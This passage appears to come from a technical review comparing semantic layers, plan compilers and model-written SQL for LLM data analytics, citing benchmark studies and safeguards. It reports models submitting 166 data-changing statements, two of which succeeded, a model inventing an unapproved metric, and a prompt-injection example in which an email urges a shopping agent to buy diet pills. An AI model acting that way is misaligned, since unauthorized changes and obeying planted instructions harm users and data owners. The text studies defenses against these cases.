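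Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells a semantic layer with a compiler, but they did not test that product. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* describes the addition as a document pasted into the prompt, with no code or tool calls, and says it takes an afternoon to write. If anything, the result is a reason to try a text file before buying a compiler. The exact figures deserve some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked all the answers, including its own. The analyst had not seen the final questions, but Rumiantsau and Fokeev concede that a file written without any contact with the benchmark might have helped less.

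Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that a compiler would do at least as well as the file, because the compiler makes the model use the right definition, while the file only advises it to. This doesn't follow, because a compiler can also fail on a question that the model could have answered in SQL. Whether it helps overall depends on how often it prevents the model from using a wrong definition and how often it fails on such questions.

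### How much is left for prewritten queries to add?

Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, provides an estimate from payment data. Ye, an independent researcher who publishes the software used in the test, took the questions from DABStep, a benchmark by the payments company Adyen and Hugging Face. Most of the hard ones concern fees. They don't require unusual SQL, but they do require knowing how the fee table works. A blank in a fee rule means that the rule applies to every case, so a query for the average fee on a credit transaction has to include the blanks:

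```
WHERE is_credit = true                         -- 0.353053, wrong
WHERE is_credit IS NULL OR is_credit = true    -- 0.352294, right
```

Ye wrote such rules into a file and gave the models tools for looking them up. A control version had the same tools and file, but with every explanation and formula blanked out. Comparing the two separates the effect of the definitions from the effect of the lookup tools. The models wrote the SQL in both versions.

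| Model | Hard questions correct, tables only | With empty lookup tools | With definitions in the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 51.2% | 77.4% |

The definitions added 26 to 36 points beyond the empty tools. On the few dozen hard questions that didn't mention fees, they gave no detectable advantage over pasting Adyen's manual into the prompt.

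Ye then turned the file's own formulas into two database views, saved queries that other queries can use like tables. When software filled in the values from each question, the views gave the right answer to all 176 hard questions they covered. Models that had the same definitions but wrote their own SQL got fewer of those questions right: GLM answered 60.8% correctly, DeepSeek 62.7% (on a smaller set, because some of its runs failed), Sonnet 73.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.9%.

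Prewritten calculations could therefore raise the weakest model's score by up to 39 points, but the strongest model's by only 5. These are upper limits because no model had to choose the view or the values, and a model in a real plan system would sometimes choose wrongly. The views also covered 53% of the hard questions, so a system restricted to them could not have scored higher than that, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.4% by writing its own SQL.

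An organisation can also benefit from prewritten calculations without banning SQL, by letting the model write queries that use the views. Ganz and Perigaud's tests at dbt Labs are consistent with this, since text-to-SQL did better after engineers remodelled the tables.

How the model receives the definitions also matters. When Ye pasted the whole manual, over 22,000 characters long, into the prompt, Sonnet 5 answered 23.8% of the hard questions correctly, barely more than with the tables alone. With the lookup tools, it answered 68.4% correctly. Some of that difference may be because Ye's file is clearer than the manual. For example, the fee table sometimes uses an empty list instead of a blank to mean "applies to everything", which is explained in the file but not in the manual. Rumiantsau and Fokeev briefly report a contrasting experiment, in which an agent that had to search for equivalent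 knowledge did no better than a model with only the tables. A short file may work better in the prompt, and a long one behind a lookup tool.

### Checking the SQL against the definitions

In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026), a data architect at Cox Automotive, tested having software also check the model's SQL and send it back if it breaks a rule. The first 100 questions are about fictional car dealers, and some users are allowed to see data for only one region or one dealer. Another 40 questions use real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator, with an added rule that each manufacturer can see only complaints about its own vehicles. In the main tests, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the SQL in all four versions.

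| What the model had | Dealers: correct | Dealers: access rule broken | Complaints: correct | Complaints: access rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All table definitions | 0% | 78% | 65% | 33% |
| Retrieved table descriptions | 0% | 53% | 62% | 25% |
| Business definitions | 50.0% | 35% | 68% | 33% |
| Business definitions, access rule and checks | 95.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The zeros in the first column arise because the approved measures exclude certain records, such as repair orders that are still open. A model given only the tables has no information about these exclusions.

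The last two rows do not establish that checking is worth as much as the definitions, because Pillai gave the final version not only checks but also the approved joins, a convention for dates, the user's access rule and up to three more attempts. The version with definitions alone received the user's identity but not what that user was allowed to see, so it could hardly have applied the access rule.

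The checks contributed little to the gain. The software sent back a query on only 9 of the 82 dealer questions that called for SQL. The final version answered 78 of the 82 correctly, compared with 41 for the version with definitions alone. At least 28 of the 37 extra correct answers therefore involved no correction, and the added information probably explains most of them.

The checks were more valuable as a safeguard. Pillai ran the full system three times with each of four models, on the complaints questions and on a harder set. None of the runs had a missing filter or a broken access rule, even with Llama-3.3-70B, which answered only 25% of the harder questions correctly. This result is partly guaranteed, because Pillai used the same checks to block queries and to grade them. It still suggests that software can enforce a few precise rules on SQL written by a weak model, though it can't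 make the model's answers correct.

### A compiler that doesn't write the final query

Kim and colleagues tested an agent that has good definitions to work from but writes the final SQL itself. With Gemini 3 Pro, it answered 515 of the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow correctly, or 94.15%. They compare this with 25.78% for the benchmark's own agent using Claude 4 Sonnet. Because the model writes the SQL, the score is not direct evidence for compiling queries from definitions, even though it looks like the strongest available.

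The comparison also has the same confound as Ai's. Kim and colleagues concede that their definitions contain knowledge of each database that the simpler systems lacked. Two of the three recurring failure types came from gaps in those definitions, such as an undeclared join or a missing column. Kim and colleagues expect to fix these by improving the definitions rather than the agent. Two of the three authors work for DAQUV, the Korean company behind the system.

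In the follow-up study by Khoeurn and colleagues, a simple lookup beat the compiler with the definitions unchanged. Two of the researchers also work for DAQUV, and the company might have hoped for the opposite result, which makes this one somewhat easier to trust.

They also repeated the test after renaming every table and column with a meaningless code such as `c_06e4c`. Without the compiler or the lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. It was 79.0% with the compiler and 87.4% with the lookup. The model needed to know what each column held, but could write the SQL itself.

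This compiler was weak, and a better one might have won. On BigQuery, the model based its final query on the compiler's output in only about 10 of 197 tasks per run, but 97% of those queries were right. Although those tasks were probably among the easier ones, the result fits Ye's finding that prewritten calculations do very well on the questions they cover.

### What definitions cannot guarantee

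An organisation with good definitions and a strong model can probably get most of the improvement in average accuracy even if it lets the model write SQL. Three other benefits are more plausibly due to the restriction: the system is limited in what it can do, it refuses instead of guessing, and the same plan always produces the same query.

Ye's experiment shows why limits matter even when users only ask questions. In the versions without rules about forbidden operations, the models submitted 166 statements to create, change or delete something in the database, and two succeeded. When the prompt listed the forbidden operations, the models submitted none. The software meant to block such statements never had to act, so this result depended entirely on the models following instructions. A read-only login or a plan language with no operation for changing data doesn't rely on the models to do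 so.

Business definitions seem to improve refusals less than they improve accuracy. Of Pillai's 100 dealer questions, 18 had no proper answer, and Opus correctly declined 16 of them both with and without the definitions. In the harder test, one question asked for a year-over-year change, which nobody had approved as a measure. Even with the definitions and the checks, Opus invented a formula for it in all three runs. A compiler has no formula for an undefined measure, so it has to stop unless the model substitutes an approved measure.

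Consistency is harder to get from definitions alone. Ye ran GLM twice on the same 401 questions with the same definitions, at temperature zero and with only a small software fix between the runs. Overall accuracy hardly changed (57.9% and 60.3%), but the answers to 94 questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A steady average is little help to an organisation that has to defend one particular figure. Rerunning saved SQL reproduces that figure, but the model will write a new query for the next person who asks. A plan system writes the same query whenever the plan is the same.

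## Which questions can a plan system no longer answer, and what does it cost to build?

A plan system can't answer a question if nobody has defined a measure or relationship that the question needs, or if the plan language has no operation for the analysis. An analyst can add a missing definition, sometimes in minutes, but a programmer has to change the compiler to add a missing operation.

### Eleven insurance questions

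In early 2026, Ganz and Perigaud repeated a test that dbt Labs first ran in 2023. The test uses 11 questions from the same insurance benchmark as Ai's experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex attempted each question 20 times by choosing metrics and groupings from dbt's semantic layer, and 20 times by writing SQL from the table definitions.

dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* explains that three of the questions need joins the layer cannot express, because they go beyond dbt Labs' limit of two links per path. dbt Labs then added three tables that joined some of the existing ones in advance, with matching definitions, and ran the test again.

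| Questions | Semantic layer | SQL by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL by GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 that the layer could express | 100% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| 3 that needed too many joins | 0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| All 11 | 72.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| All 11, after adding three tables | 98.2% with Sonnet, 100% with Codex | 90.0% | 84.1% |

The top row shows how well the layer works on questions it covers. But as in Ai's experiment, the models that wrote SQL had no business definitions. The perfect score also depended on the model. In a smaller run, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% on the same eight questions, roughly what it would score by failing one of them every time. A model can still choose the wrong metric, although Ganz and Perigaud write that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". Their published scores don't separate wrong answers from error messages.

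The layer scores 0% on the questions in the second row whatever the year or model, according to dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)*. Direct SQL has improved from 48.3% with GPT-4 in 2023 to 70% and 100% in 2026. dbt Labs describes these results as reflecting whether the model "happened to produce correct SQL", but GPT-5.3 Codex was right in all 60 runs, which is hard to attribute to luck. When the layer refused a question in 2023, it often spared the user a wrong answer, but by 2026 direct SQL would usually have answered correctly.

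The layer's overall lead of 72.7% to 64.5% therefore depends on which questions dbt Labs happened to include. At these success rates, the layer gives more correct answers than direct SQL only if it covers more than about two-thirds of the questions. With six short questions and five long ones, the layer would have scored 55%, Sonnet's SQL 66% and Codex's SQL 73%. (This counts a missing answer as being as bad as a wrong one, which many organisations would dispute.)

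The last row shows that closing the gap took little work. A language model wrote the three tables and their definitions, and Ganz and Perigaud wrote no code. But they had given the model all 11 questions and asked for the fewest additions that would cover them, and a company doesn't know in advance which questions its managers will ask. The new tables also raised the SQL scores by 20 to 26 percentage points, so a large part of the benefit did not depend on the layer.

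### A contaminated batch

Some analyses are difficult to put into a plan however good the definitions are. Suppose a drug manufacturer learns that a batch of raw material, B17, is contaminated. Workers used it to make two other batches, parts of which went into further batches, and so on. The quality manager needs a list of every batch that contains any of it. If `batches_made_from` is a reviewed function that looks up the batches made directly from another, a short program can produce the list:

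```
affected = {"B17"}
to_check = ["B17"]
while to_check:
    batch = to_check.pop()
    for product in batches_made_from(batch):
        if product not in affected:
            affected.add(product)
            to_check.append(product)
print(affected)
```

The program keeps going until it finds no new batches. A plan language without loops can follow only a fixed number of links, and nobody knows in advance how many this question needs. A plan that follows three links returns a plausible list but misses any batch reachable only through a fourth. The scoped completeness theorem for Bray and colleagues' language doesn't apply here, because it covers only analyses without loops.

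A programmer could put this loop inside an approved relationship called "contains material from", and plans could then use it like any other relationship. A manufacturer should have such a relationship ready, because recalls are foreseeable.

Other questions are harder to foresee. Suppose the manager who got a count of 17 temperature excursions wonders how many separate freezer breakdowns caused them. An analyst might decide that two excursions on the same freezer belong to one breakdown if they are less than six hours apart, then try twelve hours to see whether the answer changes. This takes a few lines of Python. In a plan system, somebody first has to define "breakdown", but the analyst is experimenting because they don't yet know which definition makes sense.

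Plans have the same limit with statistical questions. If a site had 12 deviations in one quarter and 19 in the next, a plan can return both numbers and the 58% increase. The manager may want to know whether the increase could be due to chance. If the true rate was the same in both quarters, the second would still have 19 or more of the 31 deviations about 14% of the time. A program can calculate that probability in one line, but a plan can include the test only if someone has registered it.

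Plan languages can express more than sums and averages. dbt Labs lists cumulative metrics, which total a measure over a moving period; conversion metrics, which track how often one event leads to another; and derived metrics, which combine existing metrics in a formula. None of these is a significance test. In Nottingham, users could ask about time only if an analyst had already built the dates into a concept.

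This restriction can be an advantage for a figure in an official report, because an inspector would rather see a measure the company has already approved than one an analyst has just invented. The restriction is a bigger problem for exploratory work before a report, when people are deciding what to measure.

### Changing course

A program or agent can also change its approach after seeing a result. Bussotti, Otani and Kandogan (2026), in *L.A.K.E*, give the example of a search for jobs in the Bay Area. The database stores locations only as cities, so a query for "Bay Area" returns nothing. One version of their system detects the empty result and rewrites the query to use a list of Bay Area cities.

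One study compared several ways of planning on 66 questions written by a language model, with another language model picking the correct answers. With models of the GPT-4o class, a planner that chose one step at a time took 204 seconds on average and received 19.5 picks. The best planner that wrote the whole plan in advance took 75 seconds and received 18.5. Being able to change course therefore helped very little on these questions and nearly tripled the time.

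A stronger model of the GPT-5 class received 41.5 picks and took 73 seconds when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Bussotti and colleagues did not test that model planning one step at a time, so it is unclear how much adapting the plan along the way would help. Their plans also include steps in which a model writes SQL, so the experiment tests planning ahead, not semantic plans.

In a semantic-plan system, the user can change course instead, by reading the result and asking again. That works well if the user knows that San Jose is in the Bay Area and that the database stores cities. It works less well for a ten-step analysis, because the user has to read each result and ask for the next.

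### The case for letting agents write code

Many AI developers consider code the natural way for an agent to act, because code can express loops, conditions and new calculations. An agent that writes code can make all its tool calls in one program and process the results there, instead of reading each result before choosing the next call.

The best-known early evidence is CodeAct, from 2024. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct raised success by up to 20% on tasks that needed several tools and took 30% fewer turns. The CodeAct tests used models that are now long out of date, so newer results are a better guide.

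AI companies have since built this approach into their products. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the model's input, and the model has to add them up itself. The model can instead write a program that fetches the expenses, adds them up for each person and compares the totals with the budgets. It then receives only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent.

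In Anthropic's tests, this reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy improved less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one set of tasks and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the current guide to the feature, gives newer and more mixed figures:

| Type of task | Effect on results | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web over many steps | 11% better on average | 24% fewer input tokens |
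| Managing projects with 75 tools | No change in accuracy | About 38% fewer billed input tokens |
| Customer service, with one or two calls at a time | No change | About 8% more expensive |

Outside web search, the main benefit was lower cost, and even that disappeared when the agent made only one or two calls at a time. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* similarly recommends programs when code can filter, join or total several results, and direct calls when the model has to judge each result or a person has to approve the action.

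Patel and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on 309 tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with code as with structured calls, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which each gained 10.6 percentage points. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points. These three wrote the two characters `\n` where a program needs a real line break, so any program longer than one line failed.

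Those three models lower the average for code to 77.0%, below the 78.6% for structured calls. Without them, code averages 82.3% and structured calls 78.0%. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to model generation, but GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, which wrote its line breaks correctly. A buyer should therefore test the particular model rather than rely on its generation.

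Code helped most when a task needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 could not make 100 structured calls in one response without leaving some out, but could do so easily in a program. The tools in all these tests were dummies that only returned their arguments. The scores therefore measure whether the models wrote the right calls, but give little evidence of whether they would have used real results correctly.

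These tests compared code with tool calls, and none included a semantic plan. Much of code's advantage comes from keeping intermediate results out of the model's input. A semantic plan does this too, because the database performs the whole calculation. For example, if someone has defined travel spending and travel budgets, one plan can find everyone who overspent, so a program offers nothing extra. A program does offer more on the question about the contaminated batch.

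Switching to code also has a smaller drawback. According to Anthropic's guide, the strict mode that makes the model's arguments fit a declared format doesn't work for tools called from code. Those tools then have to check their arguments themselves.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Requiring a model to answer in a fixed format can worsen its reasoning, though the best current models are little affected. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. All six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse on average when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Their average losses were about 1 to 7 percentage points when software did not enforce the format. Of the four commercial models, the three newest lost nothing under the same conditions.

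Most of the loss came from instructing the models to use the format, and comparatively little came from the software that enforced it. The models recovered most of it when they first answered in ordinary text and then converted the answer to the format.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much bigger losses on difficult mathematics when models had to fill in a long JSON form with every step of their working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it reached its output limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and it did badly even with ample room for output. When Fan made GPT-4o-mini answer through a tool call, it wrote no working and its score fell from 60% to 10%.

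Even a very strong model can lose accuracy on problems near the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133. But Fan cites a separate analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Filling in a semantic plan is much easier than solving a competition problem because the executor does the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where the format partly defines a correct answer, and the same caution applies to plans.

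In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) ran a test closer to filling in a plan. A very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the model was only instructed to use the format, 91.5% of its entries were correct. When software enforced the same format, 48.0% were correct, although every entry was valid in both versions. In 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, the only mistake was the duration. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a 180-minute meeting.

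The equivalent error in an insurance plan would be the wrong year in an otherwise correct request, and the executor would run it. This matters to a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep staff's questions private. Ray proposes the same remedy as Lee and colleagues, which is to let the model work out the answer freely before it fills in the form. The danger looks small for stronger models, since GPT-5.6 Luna rarely made errors with Ai's forms.

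### Writing the definitions

Little has been published on how much work it takes to build a plan system. Cube estimates one afternoon, but that is for a text file that a model reads, which can be much less precise than input for a compiler. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested that file but left the relationship between effort, coverage and accuracy to future research. Other studies report the size of their definitions, which is a rough guide to the effort.

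Ai's insurance model contains 26 relationships. For each one, he had to state what it connects and whether following it in each direction can multiply rows. Three also needed a business role, such as policy holder or agent. He gave a reason for every answer, and a second file links these declarations to the actual tables. Fourteen of the relationships can multiply rows when followed forwards, so an error in any of those declarations could inflate a total.

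Someone who understands the business has to decide these questions because, as Ai points out, the existing data can't settle them. Even if every policy in the database has one holder, a couple might buy a joint policy next week.

Ye's file of payment rules covers five tables but is about 60,000 characters long, nearly three times the length of the manual it came from. It defines 14 metrics. Seven of the descriptions record a choice the manual had left open, so writing definitions partly means making decisions nobody had needed to make before.

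Ye's analysis of the benchmark questions shows that preparing a calculation for each kind of question has diminishing returns. Ignoring differences in merchant, month and amount, the benchmark contains 113 kinds of question. The 12 most common kinds make up half of the benchmark, and the 27 most common make up three-quarters. An organisation that covered every kind would therefore do most of its work on the other 86, which make up the last quarter. Real questions may be even less repetitive, because the benchmark's creators produced many of theirs by varying a smaller set.

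The definitions also need maintenance. Ye estimates that prewritten calculations become less useful as models improve, but each one takes no less work to maintain. Changing the model can also create work. Ye quotes an engineer at the database company MotherDuck whose carefully tuned definitions helped a system reach 100% on the same benchmark. The engineer wrote that "the tuned artifact is coupled" to the model it serves.

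### Extending and testing the compiler

Some requests need a new operation in the compiler, and even a familiar statistic like the median can require careful work. A compiler can add up site totals to get a company total, but it can't calculate a company median from site medians. Suppose one site closed three deviations in 1, 2 and 9 days, and another closed three in 4, 5 and 6 days. The site medians are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the median of all six deviations is 4.5. To support medians, the compiler has to go back to the individual records each time it changes the grouping.

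Ai's compiler refuses a request that requires changing the grain of a measure if it has no supported method for doing so. This prevents the mistake with medians, but the user gets no answer until a programmer adds a method.

Every addition also creates combinations to test. The plan language with 15 measures, 8 groupings and 24 months allowed 2,880 plans. A sixteenth measure adds 192 plans, while a ninth grouping instead would add 360. Running the plans is easy, but a person still has to work out the right answers.

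Some checks are easier to automate. Ai's software applies eight rules when it loads the definitions and stops if any of them fails. This prevents a relationship with no matching table from reaching the compiler, but the rules don't catch a wrong formula.

### After a refusal

If a company's managers ask 1,000 questions a week and the system covers 90% of them, somebody has to deal with 100 refusals. A refusal can mean that the user lacks permission, the measure has no definition, the plan language lacks the operation, or the model misinterpreted a question that the system does cover. Each requires a different response, and neither the user nor the analyst can tell which is needed from a message that reads only "unable to answer".

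The model's own explanation may be wrong, as when the agent in Nottingham wrongly concluded that there was no concept for an age group. Pillai found that models differed in whether they recognised an undefined metric and decided to ask the user about it, and that results also varied between runs. An analyst therefore has to check that a definition is missing before writing one, or the company will end up with two definitions of the same thing.

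Ganz and Perigaud recommend direct SQL for exploratory questions that the layer doesn't cover. This shortens the queue, but for those questions it brings back the risk of queries that run and return wrong answers. Users need to know whether an answer came from the layer or from direct SQL.

Users who can't get an answer may also work around the system. None of the experiments described above followed people after a refusal, so it is unclear how often this happens. The closest support is the W3C draft's warning that people resort to clumsy workarounds when a programming language is too limited. The following possibilities are inferences from how these systems work.

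The simplest workaround is to reword the question until the system accepts it. A manager who can't get "loss ratio excluding storms" might request the ordinary loss ratio and describe it in a presentation as excluding storms. The system's log wouldn't reveal this, because it would contain a correct answer to a permitted question.

A user could also export a permitted list and finish the analysis in a spreadsheet, where adding up a column can bring back the double counting that the compiler prevents. The company can replay the export but not the final figure, because the user finished the calculation outside the system.

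Pasting the export into a public chatbot would be worse. Users would have a good reason to do it, because the chatbot could write whatever code the question needed. But patient records that a hospital had kept away from the model in its own system would then go to another company's model, and the hospital would have no record of the question or the code.

An organisation can look for signs of this without reading anyone's spreadsheets, by checking whether people often export row-level data shortly after a refusal. If they do, the refused questions show which definitions to write first.

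## Can model-written code be made safe enough instead?

An organisation can avoid many of those refusals by letting the model write the query and relying on other safeguards. These can greatly reduce the damage that model-written code does, but most do much less to make its answers correct.

The join that counted the insurer's premium of 1,000 twice would have passed checks for read-only access, permitted tables and running time.

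| Safeguard | Damage it limits | Does it stop the doubled premium? |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, permissions and time limits | Changes to data, unauthorised reading, overload | No |
| Data-flow rules inside the database | Forbidden combinations and disclosures | No |
| Independent checking of each query | Depends on the checks | Only if a check or the reviewer catches it |
| Testing code before anyone uses it | Unsafe code that scanners recognise | Yes, if the test data includes a policy with two claims |
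| Sandbox | Harm to files, networks and other programs | No |
| Approval by a person | Whatever the person recognises as harmful | Only if the person notices it |

### Guards and permissions

The simplest guards look for particular words. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds dashboards from a company's data. Its guard accepts a single statement that begins with `SELECT` or `WITH` and contains no known command for changing data. Wu and colleagues note that this is not a full parser. A word list can miss queries that change data. For example, `SELECT archive_old_claims()` contains no forbidden word, but in some databases it could run a stored function that deletes rows.

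A stricter guard parses the query, as Teixeira's does, and limits its running time and number of rows. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built one that rejects unknown tables, retired columns and joins that the semantic layer forbids.

Read-only accounts and row-level permissions are the more important protection because they still apply if the guard has a bug. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls access control the primary control because it limits exposure before a leak can happen. The survey also describes masking views, which hide some fields depending on the declared purpose. A hospital planner might see patients' ages but not their names.

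These safeguards don't ensure that a permitted query is correct. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) tested guarded SQL on a small sample of MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 94 of 100 questions correctly, and gpt-oss-20B, which can run on a laptop, answered 93. One question asked for the number of current patients aged 60 or over. Claude counted the 44 patients with no recorded date of death, but only one of them was still in hospital.

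Another 100 questions had no answer in the database, and gpt-oss-20B declined 69 of them. In 12 cases it ran valid SQL and gave the result a misleading name. For instance, when asked for invoice numbers, it returned the numbers of hospital events. A read-only guard allows all of these queries.

Lee's software also checks that the query applied the filters and period the definition requires, and that the result isn't empty or impossible. These checks rejected none of 140 correct queries. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed them during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a later round.

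Lee's system gained more from rules that decide whether to answer. If the definitions include both gross and net revenue and the user asks for "revenue", the software asks which one they mean. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system handled 43 of 80 test tasks correctly. A 32-billion-parameter model without the definitions or rules handled 24. Both handled 16 of the 32 ordinary questions correctly, so the whole difference came from the other tasks, such as questions with no answer.

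The system gave no wrong figure for any question that had an answer, but it answered 13 questions that it should have declined or queried. Lee found that some phrases in the rules could only have come from the test questions. He removed them before the test but acknowledges that having seen the questions may have influenced the design. The rules also need a semantic layer, so this version of guarded SQL doesn't save the work of writing definitions.

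### Rules that apply to every query

Permission to read a table doesn't determine how someone may combine its rows. A hospital may let a manager count patients but not publish a count based on two people. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose data flow control, in which the database system enforces such rules on every query, whoever or whatever wrote it. A rule for the hospital might be:

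```
SOURCE patients
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT patients.patient_id) >= 11
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

If the model writes a query for the number of HIV patients on each ward, software rewrites it before it runs. The result would be equivalent to this:

```
SELECT ward, COUNT(*) AS patients
FROM patients
WHERE diagnosis = 'HIV'
GROUP BY ward
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT patient_id) >= 11;
```

The added last line removes any ward with fewer than 11 such patients. Other rules could stop a bank's analysts from combining advisory data with trading data, or a school from merging test results across ethnic groups when the law requires separate figures.

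*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) reports that the rewriting added almost no time on average across five database systems. In another test, the rewriting and GPT-5.2 each had to enforce a permitted order of status changes on 1,000 updates, 30% of them invalid. Both stopped every invalid update, but the rewriting was about a hundred times faster.

The method checks one query at a time, so it would allow the hospital's counts of 12 and 11, even though their difference reveals one patient's diagnosis. It also doesn't yet cover queries that subtract one set of rows from another, such as a search for sites with no deviations.

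Nor can a rule about which rows contributed to a result detect the doubled premium. Suppose policy P1 has claims C1 and C2. The faulty query joins before adding up, and a correct one adds up first. In the notation that Summers uses, where · stands for a join and + for combining rows, the two results come from:

```
faulty query:    P1·C1 + P1·C2
correct query:   P1·(C1 + C2)
```

These expressions are identical when multiplied out. Summers deliberately treats them as the same, because databases often reorder the steps of a query to save time, and a rule should give the same result either way. But this means the rule can't distinguish a premium of 1,000 from one of 2,000. A rule can also refer to the output, but to check the total it would need the correct formula for premiums, which would be a semantic-layer definition written in a different place.

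The approach also extends to agents that do more than query a database. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to reorder a shirt. During checkout, the agent reads an email with an instruction to buy diet pills. A rule requires the product number to come from the user's order history, so the software blocks the purchase and tells the agent where to find the right product. Like CaMeL, this method tracks where values come from, but it checks each action as it comes up instead of needing the whole program in advance.

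Across four benchmarks, attack success rates fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. A language model drafted most of the rules for these tests and people checked them, so a company adopting the method would need to do similar work.

### A second opinion on each query

A checker can also try to judge whether the SQL answers the question. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026), a language model looks for the kind of mistake that doubled the premium. Before the query runs, the model checks that the joins use sensible keys, that the grain fits the question, and that the query removes duplicates in the right place. If it finds a fault, it sends the query back with advice.

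How well such checks work is an empirical question. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 800 BIRD questions, of which it got 45.1% right. He then measured how often various signals scored a random correct query above a random wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance:

| Signal | Correct query scored higher |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 50.0% |
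| The model writes the same query repeatedly | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o and Claude together | 82.2% |

The two judges worked better together because they made different mistakes. When the system answered only if their combined score was high enough, it answered 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. For every 100 questions, that means about 20 right answers, 6 or 7 wrong ones and 73 refusals, compared with 45 right and 55 wrong without the judges.

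A stronger model would write better SQL, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. GPT-4o-mini was worse at judging queries written by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, with a score of 67.7%. Faulty reference queries can also distort the measured error rate. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), two hospital database engineers reviewed problems that an AI audit had reported in a benchmark's reference queries. They confirmed 91.2% of the clearest cases but only 27.6% of a less certain group.

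*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, which combines fixed checks with review by a second model. It is designed for research data on 532 babies who had lost oxygen and blood supply around birth. ChatGPT writes and runs the SQL, then drafts an answer. Software checks the draft for problems such as missing denominators, wrong units and values outside the expected range. If the draft passes, Claude compares the question, SQL and result with clinical constraints that people wrote beforehand.

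Claude can accept the answer, trigger one repair or abstain, but it can't supply a different number. In a repair, ChatGPT writes a new query for the same question, and that query goes through all the checks again. If the second attempt also fails, the user gets no answer.

Dehkalani and colleagues prove a limited guarantee. Suppose that every fixed check *C* is sound, meaning that a draft *z* passes it only if *z* really has the property *P* that the check covers:

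```
C(z) = 1  ⇒  P(z) = 1
```

Every answer the system releases then has all the properties on the list. The guarantee doesn't cover anything not on the list, so a doubled total could pass if there is no check for repeated rows. CLEAR-Med is less exposed to that error because its data is in one table, with one row per baby.

The published test covers only ChatGPT's part, without the checks or Claude's review. ChatGPT answered 83 of 125 questions correctly, or 66.4%. It got all the counts right but only 30% of the comparisons between groups.

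Dehkalani and colleagues give a way to calculate what the missing stages might add. Ignoring repairs, the share of questions that end in a wrong answer is the share of drafts that are wrong, times the share of those that the fixed checks miss, times the share of the remaining errors that Claude misses. With 33.6% of drafts wrong, if each stage missed half, about 8% of questions would end in a wrong answer (0.336 × 0.5 × 0.5). Claude would probably find the remaining errors harder than average to catch, because the fixed checks would already have removed the obvious ones.

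### Writing the code once

Checks on each new query have to finish while the user waits. *Compiled AI* has the model write the code ahead of time, which leaves time for proper testing. The model fills in 20 to 50 lines of a template that programmers have already tested, and the result goes through four stages:

1. **Security:** scanners look for known dangerous patterns, such as code that lets a user's text become part of an SQL command.
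2. **Syntax:** software checks that the code is well formed and that its data types match.
3. **Execution:** the code runs in a sandbox on test inputs.
4. **Accuracy:** software compares the outputs with known right answers.

If a stage fails, the model tries again with the error messages. In a test with 400 tasks that required choosing the right function and its arguments, 384 programs passed. The other 16 passed the first three stages but failed on accuracy. They would have run without an error message and returned wrong values.

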